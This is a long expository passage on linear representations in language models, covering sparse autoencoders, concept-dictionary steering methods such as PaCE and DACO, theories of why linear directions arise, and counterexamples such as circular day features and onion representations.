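In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, and found millions of features. The best-known one responded strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that, in several languages, this feature also had the highest average activation on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge. PaCE's dictionary contains only single English words, so it couldn't have had an entry for the bridge.

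When the researchers raised the strength of this feature, the model brought its replies back to the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* announced a public version of the altered model, which stayed online for 24 hours. Changing a feature's strength from f to f′ adds (f′ − f) times its direction to the activation. The demonstration shows that a direction found without labels can have a strong and recognisable effect on a large model.

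It doesn't show that the feature means only "Golden Gate Bridge". *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects to naming a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly, and says that most of the texts that activate this feature at all have nothing to do with the bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* acknowledges a related difficulty, that it is hard to measure how reliably a feature responds to all the texts that fit its description. Lee and colleagues point out that the bridge is also awkward for definitions based on contrast pairs because it has no natural opposite.

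The two methods also compute their weights differently. Sparse coding solves a separate problem for every activation, while an autoencoder computes the weights in one pass through its encoder, which is faster but may make them less accurate (*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, 2026). *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial activations, made by adding up known directions with known weights. In the easiest setting, a standard autoencoder recovered the 3,072 directions almost perfectly, and the correlation between its weights and the true ones was 0.83. Keeping its dictionary but solving for each activation's weights separately, as PaCE does, raised the correlation to 0.98. With four times as many directions, the autoencoder failed to learn the right dictionary, and solving for the weights separately hardly helped.

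Choi and colleagues then solved for the weights separately during training too. They also recomputed the chosen weights without the penalty, to correct the shrinkage that left 3% of the red in the apple example. Their method recovered the true directions and weights almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. Nobody knows the true directions in real vision and language models, so there they checked whether two training runs with different random starts found the same ones. Ordinary autoencoders often find quite different dictionaries from run to run. The new method's dictionaries agreed 17.6% better than the average of six kinds of autoencoder, and its weights agreed 35.9% better.

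This supports PaCE's choice to solve for the weights separately, but not its use of a fixed list of words. It also doesn't test the linear representation hypothesis, because the artificial activations were built as sums of directions. Agreement between runs on a real model would be reassuring, but two runs can find the same structure even if the model doesn't use it.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and argued that four achievements must be distinguished. An autoencoder may recover the true structure of artificial data. Its features may have descriptions that predict when they will be active. An explanation based on those features may match what the model computes. Editing the features may improve performance on a task. None of these guarantees the others. By this standard, PaCE's safety results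 are evidence that its edits are useful, but they provide little evidence about whether its 10,000 directions are the ones Llama 2 uses.

The review also gives a general reason to keep the residual. Replacing the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and then editing a feature changes the output partly through reconstruction errors. Adding only the difference made by the edit to the original activation avoids this, and PaCE's subtraction has this form.

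People who already know what they want to control may not need a learned dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language, in which the plain difference in means scored 84.5 and the difference in means computed from autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two results come from different layers, so the autoencoder may not be the only cause of the gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues still advise people with a known target to try a direction computed without a dictionary first. They see a better case for autoencoders when researchers want to discover features they didn't think to look for, or to use the same set of features for many different questions.

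### Later versions of PaCE

*Concept Lancet* (2025) applies the decomposition to image generators. It replaces a concept and gives the new one the same weight, rather than only deleting the old one. To make a picture of an ordinary bicycle rusty, it finds the weight of "normal" in the picture's vector and gives that weight to "rusty". The picture therefore determines the strength of the edit, whereas plain vector addition leaves the user to choose it.

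The most direct test of PaCE comes from a team that includes its lead author. In *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with models that take both images and text. They built a new dictionary of about 15,000 concepts from WordNet, a lexical database, and computed each concept's direction as a difference in means over captioned photographs. They then compared PaCE's decomposition with vector addition and with a new method, DACO.

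DACO combines the two kinds of dictionary. It starts an autoencoder's directions at the concept vectors, then trains the autoencoder on real activations. DACO then labels a direction as undesirable if it is close to the average of the most undesirable concept vectors, and labels desirable directions the same way. At inference time, it sets the undesirable features to zero and increases the desirable ones.

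The safety scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are for prompts designed to get around the models' safety training. MMMU is a test of college-level questions about images.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL: safety | Qwen2.5-VL: MMMU | LLaVA-1.6: safety | LLaVA-1.6: MMMU | InternVL3.5: safety | InternVL3.5: MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.543 | 0.546 | 0.203 | 0.346 | 0.649 | 0.663 |
| Vector addition | 0.675 | 0.441 | 0.559 | 0.292 | 0.847 | 0.532 |
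| PaCE's decomposition | 0.752 | 0.496 | 0.690 | 0.326 | 0.926 | 0.595 |
| DACO | 0.841 | 0.521 | 0.803 | 0.331 | 0.970 | 0.620 |

PaCE's decomposition made all three models safer than vector addition did, and it reduced their general ability less. In the other safety tests, vector addition did better only on LLaVA. This comparison is fairer than the one on Llama 2, because vector addition now also used several concepts, subtracting undesirable vectors and adding desirable ones. But the steering strengths for vector addition were taken from earlier papers, and lower ones might have preserved more of the models' ability, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the decomposition itself contributes.

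The decomposition also led to fewer unnecessary refusals than vector addition. Given harmless requests that look risky, the models refused 9% without an edit, 18% with vector addition and 12% with PaCE's decomposition. The main drawback was again speed. Solving for the weights and applying the edit added 49% to the time per token, compared with 15% for DACO, whose encoder takes almost no time.

DACO strengthens desirable features, while the decomposition only removes undesirable ones, so DACO's better results don't prove that learned directions are better than directions for words. Luo, Yang and colleagues tested the value of the word list separately by training the same autoencoders from random starting values. Starting from the concept vectors instead raised the safety score from 0.736 to 0.808 for one type of autoencoder, but only from 0.822 to 0.841 for the better type, which could therefore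 learn most of what it needed from the activations alone.

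## Why would training produce linear directions?

Training rewards a language model only for giving a high probability to the word that comes next in real text. Attributes such as sentiment might still end up as directions without anyone designing them that way, partly because the last step of the network computes a word's score as a dot product.

### What the output step requires

A token's score is z · u, for a final activation z and the token's output vector u. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, so for any two tokens a and b

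log[p(a)/p(b)] = z · (u(a) − u(b))

Suppose we rewrite a text informally, which changes its final activation from z to z′. Suppose also that this shifts the log-odds between any two tokens by an amount that doesn't depend on what the text is about. For "hi" against "hello" the shift is always 2, and for "buddy" against "sir" it is always 3. The difference d = z′ − z must then satisfy

d · (u(hi) − u(hello)) = 2

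d · (u(buddy) − u(sir)) = 3

In two dimensions, these equations are enough to determine d. If u(hi) − u(hello) is (2, 0) and u(buddy) − u(sir) is (1, 1), the only solution is d = (1, 2), regardless of the text. A real model has thousands of dimensions, but its vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, which gives enough equations as long as the output vectors differ in every direction. So if the model has learned the right probabilities, an attribute that shifts log-odds by the same amounts in every context must correspond to a constant difference vector.

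The argument also works for the output vectors of words. If the probability ratio of "queen" to "king" equals that of "woman" to "man" in every context, and the final activations span the whole space, then u(queen) − u(king) must equal u(woman) − u(man), so the four vectors form the parallelogram from the word analogies.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the shifts are the same in every text. Informality may change the odds of "buddy" against "sir" a lot in a conversation but hardly at all in a recipe. If the shifts vary a little between texts, d does too, and we should expect only an approximate direction.

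*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier theories of word vectors relied on similar reasoning. In a theory by Arora and colleagues (2016), a hidden vector drifts over a sphere as a text goes on, and words whose vectors are close to it are more likely to appear. The dot product of two word vectors then reflects, on a log scale, how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict. "King" and "queen" differ by the same vector as "man" and "woman" if replacing "king" with "queen" changes the log-frequency of each neighbouring word by the same amount as replacing "man" with "woman".

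### One vector to measure, another to steer

The difference u(queen) − u(king) measures gender, because its dot product with z gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king". But adding it to z may also change other attributes, so Park and colleagues looked for a steering vector that changes gender without changing any attribute that can vary independently of it, such as language. They call two attributes causally separable if all combinations of their values exist, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show for gender and language.

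Suppose a vocabulary contains only these four words:

| Word | Output vector | Change in score after adding (1, 0) | Change in score after adding (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| queen | (0, −1) | 0 | +1 |
| roi | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| reine | (2, 1) | +2 | +1 |

"Queen" minus "king" is (2, 0), so the direction (1, 0) measures gender. Adding (1, 0) favours feminine words, but it also favours French ones, because the score of "reine" rises by 2 more than the score of "queen". Adding (1, −1) instead changes only gender.

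Park and colleagues' formula for the steering vector is

Σ⁻¹g

where g is the measuring vector and Σ is the covariance of the output vectors across the vocabulary. Here Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and Σ⁻¹(1, 0) is indeed (1, −1). The derivation assumes that separable attributes are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so that knowing a randomly chosen word is French tells us little about its gender.

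Park and colleagues define lengths and angles with the causal inner product, which replaces the dot product of two measuring vectors g and h with g · Σ⁻¹h. Gender, (1, 0), and language, (1, 1), have an ordinary dot product of 1 but a causal inner product of 0, so they are perpendicular under the new rule. They need a new rule because training doesn't determine ordinary angles. A change of units like the one in Yao and colleagues' argument alters the angles between output vectors but leaves every score, and so every probability, the same. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions allow a whole family of such inner products, from which they chose the simplest.

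They tested these ideas on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 attributes, mostly from the BATS analogy test. For every attribute except the relation between a thing and its part, the difference between two paired words lined up with the average difference for the other pairs better than differences between random words did. When they added the gender vector after "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five. In the same kind of test, the edit barely changed the odds of "King" against "king", so it didn't affect capitalisation.

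### Perpendicular by chance

Park and colleagues also found that most pairs of their attributes were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, as their theory predicts. This is much weaker evidence than it seems, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, so about 97% of random pairs are within two degrees of a right angle.

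Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, made this objection to Park and colleagues' paper and to a follow-up on categories such as mammals and animals. They ran the follow-up's code on nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and got the same near-perpendicular pattern. They also got it when they used random output vectors instead of a trained model's. Words for joy were spread around zero along the sadness direction, although we would expect opposites to have negative values.

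The causal inner product itself makes perpendicular directions more likely. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ evens out the spread of the output vectors, which pushes them apart. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* shows that if a model had at least as many dimensions as words, this inner product could make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular, regardless of their meaning.

The objection removes only one piece of evidence. Chance doesn't explain why paired words line up better than random ones, why adding the gender vector produces "queen", or why related attributes in Park and colleagues' results, such as the different verb forms, were less perpendicular than unrelated ones. A more serious limitation is that their method needs pairs of single-token words. Golechha and colleagues note that it is unclear how to define truthfulness or sycophancy with such pairs.

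### What gradient descent adds

Jiang and colleagues model text with a set of hidden yes-or-no attributes. A context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes some attributes, like royalty, and leaves others, like gender, for the next word to settle. They prove that if the model learns the same log-odds for an attribute in every context that leaves it open, the differences between the vectors of paired words are parallel, apart from components that have no effect in those contexts. This is close to the argument from the output step. The log-odds condition holds if the attributes are statistically independent, but real attributes often aren't.

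Their more original result concerns contexts that fix the attribute. If a context rules out feminine words, the probability of "queen" should be zero, which no finite score can give. Training therefore keeps lengthening the difference v = u(queen) − u(king). With one feminine context, whose final activation is w₁, and one masculine context, w₀, the simplified loss is

exp(−v · w₁) + exp(v · w₀)

The difference between "woman" and "man" has the same loss as the other difference, so gradient descent moves both in the same direction. Suppose w₁ = (1, 0) and w₀ = (−1, 0), and one difference starts at (0, 3) and the other at (0, −2). Their second entries never change, because the loss doesn't depend on them. Their first entries grow without limit, and each equals log(1 + 2t) after time t, in arbitrary units.

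| First entry | Cosine between the two differences | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.71 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 11,000 |
| 100 | 0.999 | about 10⁴³ |

The two differences start out exactly opposite and become parallel only in the limit, and the last part of that change would be impractically slow. The starting values matter a lot. If the second entries were 0.3 and −0.2 instead, the cosine would be almost 0.99 by time 10.

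Jiang and colleagues prove this alignment with the context vectors held fixed. They also prove that if gradient descent trains the word and context vectors together, the difference between the context vectors, w₁ − w₀, aligns with the word differences too. This second proof assumes all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long. If its result held for real models, the same vector could measure and steer an attribute without any special inner product.

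In simulations with three to seven attributes, the average cosine between differences for the same attribute was at least 0.97, even though the attributes depended on one another. Jiang and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2 by averaging the differences between its final activations for French and Spanish versions of the same sentences and comparing the result with Park and colleagues' word vectors. As predicted, the average difference was more similar to the vectors for related language pairs than to those for unrelated attributes, though the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

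### How far the alignment gets

Real training stops long before it reaches any limit. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) works out the whole course of training for a small linear network that learns about objects with two attributes, shape and colour. It measures the alignment α, the cosine between the step from red circle to red square and the step from blue circle to blue square.

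The result depends on how much the two attributes interact. Let ν be the strength of the part of the data that depends on the combination of shape and colour, divided by the strength of the part that depends on shape alone. In language, the interaction between gender and royalty would be zero if "queen" differed from "king" in exactly the way "woman" differs from "man". If the interaction is ν₁ in the inputs and ν₂ in the outputs the network must learn, training ends at

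α = (1 − r)/(1 + r), where r = √(ν₁ν₂)

If either interaction is zero, the alignment is perfect. If both are 0.25, α is 0.6 and the two steps are 53 degrees apart.

Imperfect alignment makes probes less reliable in new contexts. Suppose a shape probe fitted to blue objects misclassifies 2.3% of them. By Yang and colleagues' approximation, a probe fitted to red objects would misclassify about 12% of the blue ones if the alignment α were 0.6 and the spread along both directions were the same. If α were 0, it would do no better than guessing.

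The exact solution assumes a symmetric dataset and an output layer that adjusts instantly to the rest of the network, so partial alignment is a more realistic prediction than perfect alignment. In an image network that Yang and colleagues trained, α fluctuated during training and levelled off well below 1. Hu and colleagues' finding that context shifts words in partly shared directions also looks more like partial alignment.

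Yang and colleagues extend the theory to networks with nonlinear neurons and predict that passing through the nonlinearity weakens alignment. They report evidence for this in DINOv3, an image model, and Gemma 4, a 2026 language model. Researchers have tested few other predictions in this area on a language model that recent. Removing nonlinearities from the two models also helped linear probes work on new kinds of data.

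### Does a reading measure confidence?

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, give a possible answer to what the distance along a direction means. They also treat attributes as hidden causes of the text, and prove that under certain conditions the final activation is approximately

z ≈ Aℓ + b

where ℓ lists the log-probability of every value of every attribute, given the text. Each column of A is then the vector for one value, such as positive sentiment, and the text's evidence for that value determines how much of the vector the activation contains.

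For example, suppose a review is at first equally likely to be positive or negative, and then further text makes it 99% likely to be positive. The log-probability of "positive" rises from −0.69 to −0.01, and the log-probability of "negative" falls from −0.69 to −4.61. If the vectors for the two attributes are equally long, most of the change in the activation would come from ruling out "negative". A log-probability of 0 means certainty, whereas a sparse autoencoder treats a strength of 0 as the absence of a feature. Liu and colleagues conclude that methods for finding concepts should require few attributes to have high probability, instead of requiring most strengths to be zero.

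The theorem requires that the output vectors differ in enough directions, that single tokens carry only limited information about the attributes, and that the text determines almost every attribute that affects the next word. The last condition is doubtful for prompts like "The ruler of a kingdom is a", which leave the ruler's gender open.

Liu and colleagues built a concept-finding method on the theorem and report that it outperformed sparse autoencoders on Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. This supports the method, but it could work well for reasons other than the theorem. A more direct test of the theorem would compare readings with known probabilities on artificial text.

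### Why the middle layers might be linear too

These proofs about language models all start from the formula for the output step, so they cover only the last layer, not the middle layers where researchers usually steer. Lee and colleagues point out the same limit in Park and colleagues' work.

Elhage and colleagues (2022), who popularized the term "linear representation hypothesis", argued informally that linear storage is convenient at every layer. A neuron begins by taking a dot product with the activation, so it can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step. A feature stored in a more complicated way would need extra steps first. The argument applies only to features that are linearly readable as well as linearly stored, a distinction Garg and colleagues draw. It also doesn't require a model to use a single direction, because a neuron can read either coordinate of the circle of weekdays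 just as easily.

*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent can teach a small transformer to name a country's capital, for example, by adding a vector for the task to the vector for the country. The transformer learns this from questions and answers, but memorises details instead if trained only on lists of countries and capitals. However, the proof assumes that words are already represented as sums of perpendicular attribute vectors, so it explains how a model could learn to use such directions but not where they come from.

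Another problem for linear storage is that an activation with 4,096 entries has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that models get around this limit through superposition, which stores features in directions that are only nearly perpendicular. High-dimensional spaces have room for a huge number of these directions, the same fact that weakens Park and colleagues' evidence.

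Superposition causes interference between features. If we measure one feature by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction, every other active feature adds a small error. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions and features of strength 1, each error is typically about 0.016. The errors from 20 other active features partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.07, which is small compared with the feature's strength of 1. With 1,000 other active features, the typical error would be about 0.5, so superposition works only if few features are active at a time.

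Garg and colleagues' bounds are stricter because they cover every combination of k active features, including those whose errors all have the same sign. In that case 20 errors of 0.016 add up to 0.31. If k doubles, each error must be half as large to keep the same total. Errors shrink in proportion to 1/√d, so the number of dimensions d must quadruple, which is why their result on linear reading contains the square of k. The number of dimensions required grows only with the logarithm of the total number of stored features, so going from one million features to two million raises it by about 5%.

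Garg and colleagues prove that no other linear arrangement does much better, and that adding a threshold or a simple nonlinear function to each probe hardly helps. They also show that, as with "cat" and "happy", feature directions needn't be nearly perpendicular to one another if each probe vector is nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions. So a layer could hold a vast number of linearly readable features, which makes the hypothesis possible, but the proofs don't show that training produces such a layer.

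### Common facts and rare facts

If linear structure depends on learning the right probabilities, it should be clearest for things a model has seen often. Merullo, Smith and colleagues tested this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), using Hernandez and colleagues' linear maps from a subject to a fact. They studied 24 relations, such as a country's capital and a band's lead singer, in GPT-J and two OLMo models. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, they counted how often each subject and object appeared together in about two trillion tokens of training text.

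They tested each map by using it to edit the activation for one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer, for example that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and objects occurred together. The correlation was 0.66 with the frequency of subjects alone and 0.59 with the frequency of objects alone.

| Model | Average co-occurrences above which edits worked over 90% of the time |
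|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | about 2,000 |
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | about 4,000 |

The thresholds held throughout training. Relations that had passed them by 41 billion tokens, early in the run, usually already had good linear maps. The smaller OLMo model needed more examples than the larger one, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

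Rare facts may not have a linear map even when the model gets them right. The larger OLMo model named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given a few examples, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average in the training data. The edits also did poorly on companies and their chief executives, which may explain why Hernandez and colleagues' linear methods failed on that relation.

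The link is regular enough that researchers can estimate how often an object appeared in a model's training text from how well the linear maps work. Merullo and colleagues trained a model to make this estimate on OLMo, then applied it to GPT-J. For 65% of objects, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% when they used only GPT-J's accuracy and probabilities. Individual estimates could still be far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

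All of this evidence is correlational. Models also recall frequent facts better, and relations between famous countries and cities may be simpler in other ways than those between stars and constellations. The study also tested whole linear maps, so it doesn't establish that a frequent attribute such as politeness is represented by a single direction. Merullo and colleagues suggest controlling what a model represents linearly by changing how often facts appear in its training data. Training otherwise identical models on data with different fact frequencies would also test whether frequency is the cause.

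## What evidence counts against the linear representation hypothesis?

When researchers can't find a linear map for a rare fact, such as a star's constellation, their method may be at fault. Features with a clear shape other than a line are better evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

### Days on a circle

A sparse autoencoder may spread one feature over many similar directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped such directions and plotted the activations reconstructed from each group. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

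Suppose the circle has radius 1 and Monday is at (1, 0). Each day is then 51.4 degrees further round than the day before.

| Day | Position | Position two days later | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | (−0.223, 0.975) | (−1.223, 0.975) |
| Thursday | (−0.901, 0.434) | (−0.223, −0.975) | (0.678, −1.409) |

"Two days later" is a rotation by 102.9 degrees. The two steps in the table are equally long but point about 154 degrees apart, so no single vector can produce both. Adding Monday's step to Thursday gives (−2.124, 1.409), which is about 2.5 times as far from the centre as any day and still points within 8 degrees of Thursday. Averaging over all seven days doesn't help either, because the steps lead round the circle and back to the start. They add up to zero, so the difference in means is the zero vector.

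No single vector can be added to every day on the circle to give the day two days later, but other linear methods still work. The component along (1, 0) is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a linear probe can detect Monday. Adding (3, 0) moves every day to within 20 degrees of Monday's direction, so a steering vector could push the model towards Monday. A single matrix can also rotate every day forward by two days, which fits the linear form Wz + c that Hernandez and colleagues used for relations.

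To check whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months. The researchers then replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. But GPT-2 got only 8 of the day questions right, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

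*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by ordinary addition rather than by rotating around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of an activation from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model wrote the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never wrote a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, led to different numbers, although both sums would share one point on a circle of twelve months.

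This result is compatible with the replacement experiment. The model may read the starting month from the circle and convert it to a number before adding, in which case it would use the circle to store months but not to add them.

Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday on the circle of weekdays in Mistral 7B, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small. Clock times caused shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by about a minute. The prediction changed by one to two hours when the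 activation was moved the same distance along a direction outside the circle's plane, computed from early and late times. So time of day seems to have a separate, ordinary direction.

Prompts that expressed uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the activations towards the centre of the circle, so they didn't produce points along the arc between the two days either. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. They acknowledge that this is unsurprising for weekdays, which are discrete anyway, and that features like colour might behave differently.

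### Numbers on a spiral

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalized helix, a shape that combines a line with several circles. One coordinate rises steadily with the number, while the others repeat with fixed periods.

Take a circle with period 10, on which the number n is at 36n degrees. The numbers 4, 14 and 24 are then all at the same point, so the angle gives the last digit. To add 6 and 8, a model can add their angles:

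216° + 288° = 504°, which is the same angle as 144° = 4 × 36°

The result is the angle for 4, the last digit of 14. Circles with other periods and the rising coordinate supply the rest of the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm. They report causal evidence that the helix matters for addition and subtraction, and to some extent for multiplication and division.

Llama-3.1-8B uses the same kind of circles to add months. Feucht and colleagues found that the circles have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 7 for weekdays or 12 for months, and traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer. They had identified the circles using ordinary addition, and editing them also changed the answers to calendar questions as predicted. But the edits had to be ten times as large as the natural values, so later layers may also rely on other information.

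Linear probes can still recover a number's size and parity from the helix, despite its curved shape. One coordinate rises with the number, so a linear probe can use it to estimate size. That coordinate alone would be little help in picking out odd numbers, but a circle with period 2 places odd and even numbers at opposite points, so a linear probe can separate them.

### Information stored in size

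In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found a more radical exception than circles and spirals, which still have directions in them. They trained gated recurrent units, networks that read one token at a time and update a single vector, to memorise a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks recorded the token at each position by the size, not the direction, of its contribution to the vector.

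Decimal numbers work in a similar way. If we store the digits 3, 7 and 2 as 3.72, we have to remove the 3 and then multiply by ten to read the second digit. No single threshold or linear formula can extract it, because the first digit has ten times as much influence on the number as the second. The researchers call their version an onion because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. Any direction cuts across several of these layers, so a linear probe for one position also picks up the others.

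The onion is a clear counterexample to the claim that all neural networks store all features as directions, but only networks with 48 or 64 entries in their vector relied on it entirely. Those with 128 or more used a separate linear subspace for each position. GPT-2-XL has 1,600 entries and a different architecture, so the onion is probably weak evidence about how language models store topic or sentiment.

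### What survives

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that a circle lies in a plane, and a plane through the origin is a linear subspace just as a line is. Engels and colleagues accept this in a footnote. They split the hypothesis into two parts, that every feature lies on a line and that an activation is a sum of a few active features. They reject only the claim about lines and propose

z = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

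where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers and the matrix Vᵢ places it in the activation space. If fᵢ has one entry, this is an ordinary direction. For the days of the week, f has two entries and V has two columns, which span the plane of the circle.

The reply is correct, but it needs a limit on the number of dimensions. Any seven points fit in a subspace of at most seven dimensions, so finding a subspace that contains the seven days of the week is informative only because it has just two dimensions.

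Treating the plane as one feature instead of two also needs a justification. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its parts vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude would form a reducible feature if they were independent, but a circle isn't reducible, because each coordinate restricts the other. Real data satisfy the definition only to a degree. The three GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups on the researchers' combined score. The researchers were unsure why they hadn't found more interpretable features of this kind.

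The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a single direction, is therefore false. A revised version, that features occupy small linear subspaces whose contents add together, can account for the representations of days and numbers but not for the onion representation. All three findings are consistent with the weak version, that some features are directions.

Word order poses a different problem, since a plain sum of concept vectors is the same in any order. "The chef will see the actor" and "the actor will see the chef" would get the same activation. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models instead store each word together with its role. They multiply a vector f for the word by a vector r for the role, so that every entry of f meets every entry of r:

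z = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

If the roles are (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object, the subject's word vector fills one half of the list inside the brackets and the object's word vector fills the other, so "chef" as subject and "chef" as object are different directions.

Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to sentences with a subject, a verb and an object. It explained over 60% of the variation in three language models' activations at the full stop and over 90% in three models built to produce sentence embeddings. Once the roles are fixed, the formula is linear in the words, so it also predicts that linear probes and vector analogies will work. The researchers allowed the input sentences as answers when they tested analogies, which avoids the flaw in the early word-vector tests. On this account, directions still exist but are specific to a word's role. A vector for "chef"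 computed from texts where the chef is always the subject may be of little use when the chef is the object.

### Does steering gain from more directions?

If a feature fills a plane or a larger subspace, a single vector may miss part of it. A conceptor, which Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, applied to language models, is a matrix that keeps a whole subspace. To build one for sentiment, they pooled activations from positive and negative sentences and found the main directions in them. If the average squared reading along a direction is σ, the conceptor multiplies readings along it by

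σ/(σ + a⁻²)

where a sets how wide the subspace is. With a = 10, a direction with σ = 1 keeps 99% of its reading, one with σ = 0.01 keeps half, and one with σ = 0.0001 keeps 1%. This is a softer version of projecting onto a subspace, which would keep or drop each direction entirely.

On three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, conceptors matched or beat added vectors at layers where the concept occupied several dimensions, and 13% of their outputs were degenerate, compared with 58% for added vectors. In the Gemma models, the sentiment subspace contains at least 95% of the difference in means. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues argue from this that conceptors can achieve any effect of an added vector, but a conceptor by itself only multiplies an activation's components along its main directions by numbers between 0 and 1, so it can't turn a negative component into a positive one. It also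 can't lengthen an activation, which may be why conceptors produced fewer degenerate outputs. The 58% failure rate suggests that the added vectors were too long for a fair comparison.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use a subspace only to clean up a steering vector. They find directions along which examples of the target concept spread widely from the overall average but examples of other concepts don't. They then project the target's mean difference onto those directions and add the result as usual. To test this, they built training sets in which about 90% of the examples shared one topic. The uncleaned vector's score fell by 46%, and the cleaned vector's fell by 12%.

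Here are their results for Gemma-2-9B. The fixed version uses the same settings for every concept, and the tuned version uses settings chosen separately for each concept.

| Method | TruthfulQA (0–100) | AxBench (0–2) | Personality (0–100) | Emotion (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Difference in means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Cleaned vector, fixed | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
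| Cleaned vector, tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

The tuned version beat all six other steering methods in every test on three models. Some of its advantage comes from having more settings to tune, since the fixed version did slightly worse than the plain difference in means on personality. The gains on the other three tests are large even without tuning. But the final edit is still one added vector, so these results show the benefit of choosing the vector better, not of steering in many directions.

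Steering can also follow a curve instead of a straight line. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for days, months, letters or ages. They then moved activations in Llama-3.1-8B from one value to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became likelier than any single day.

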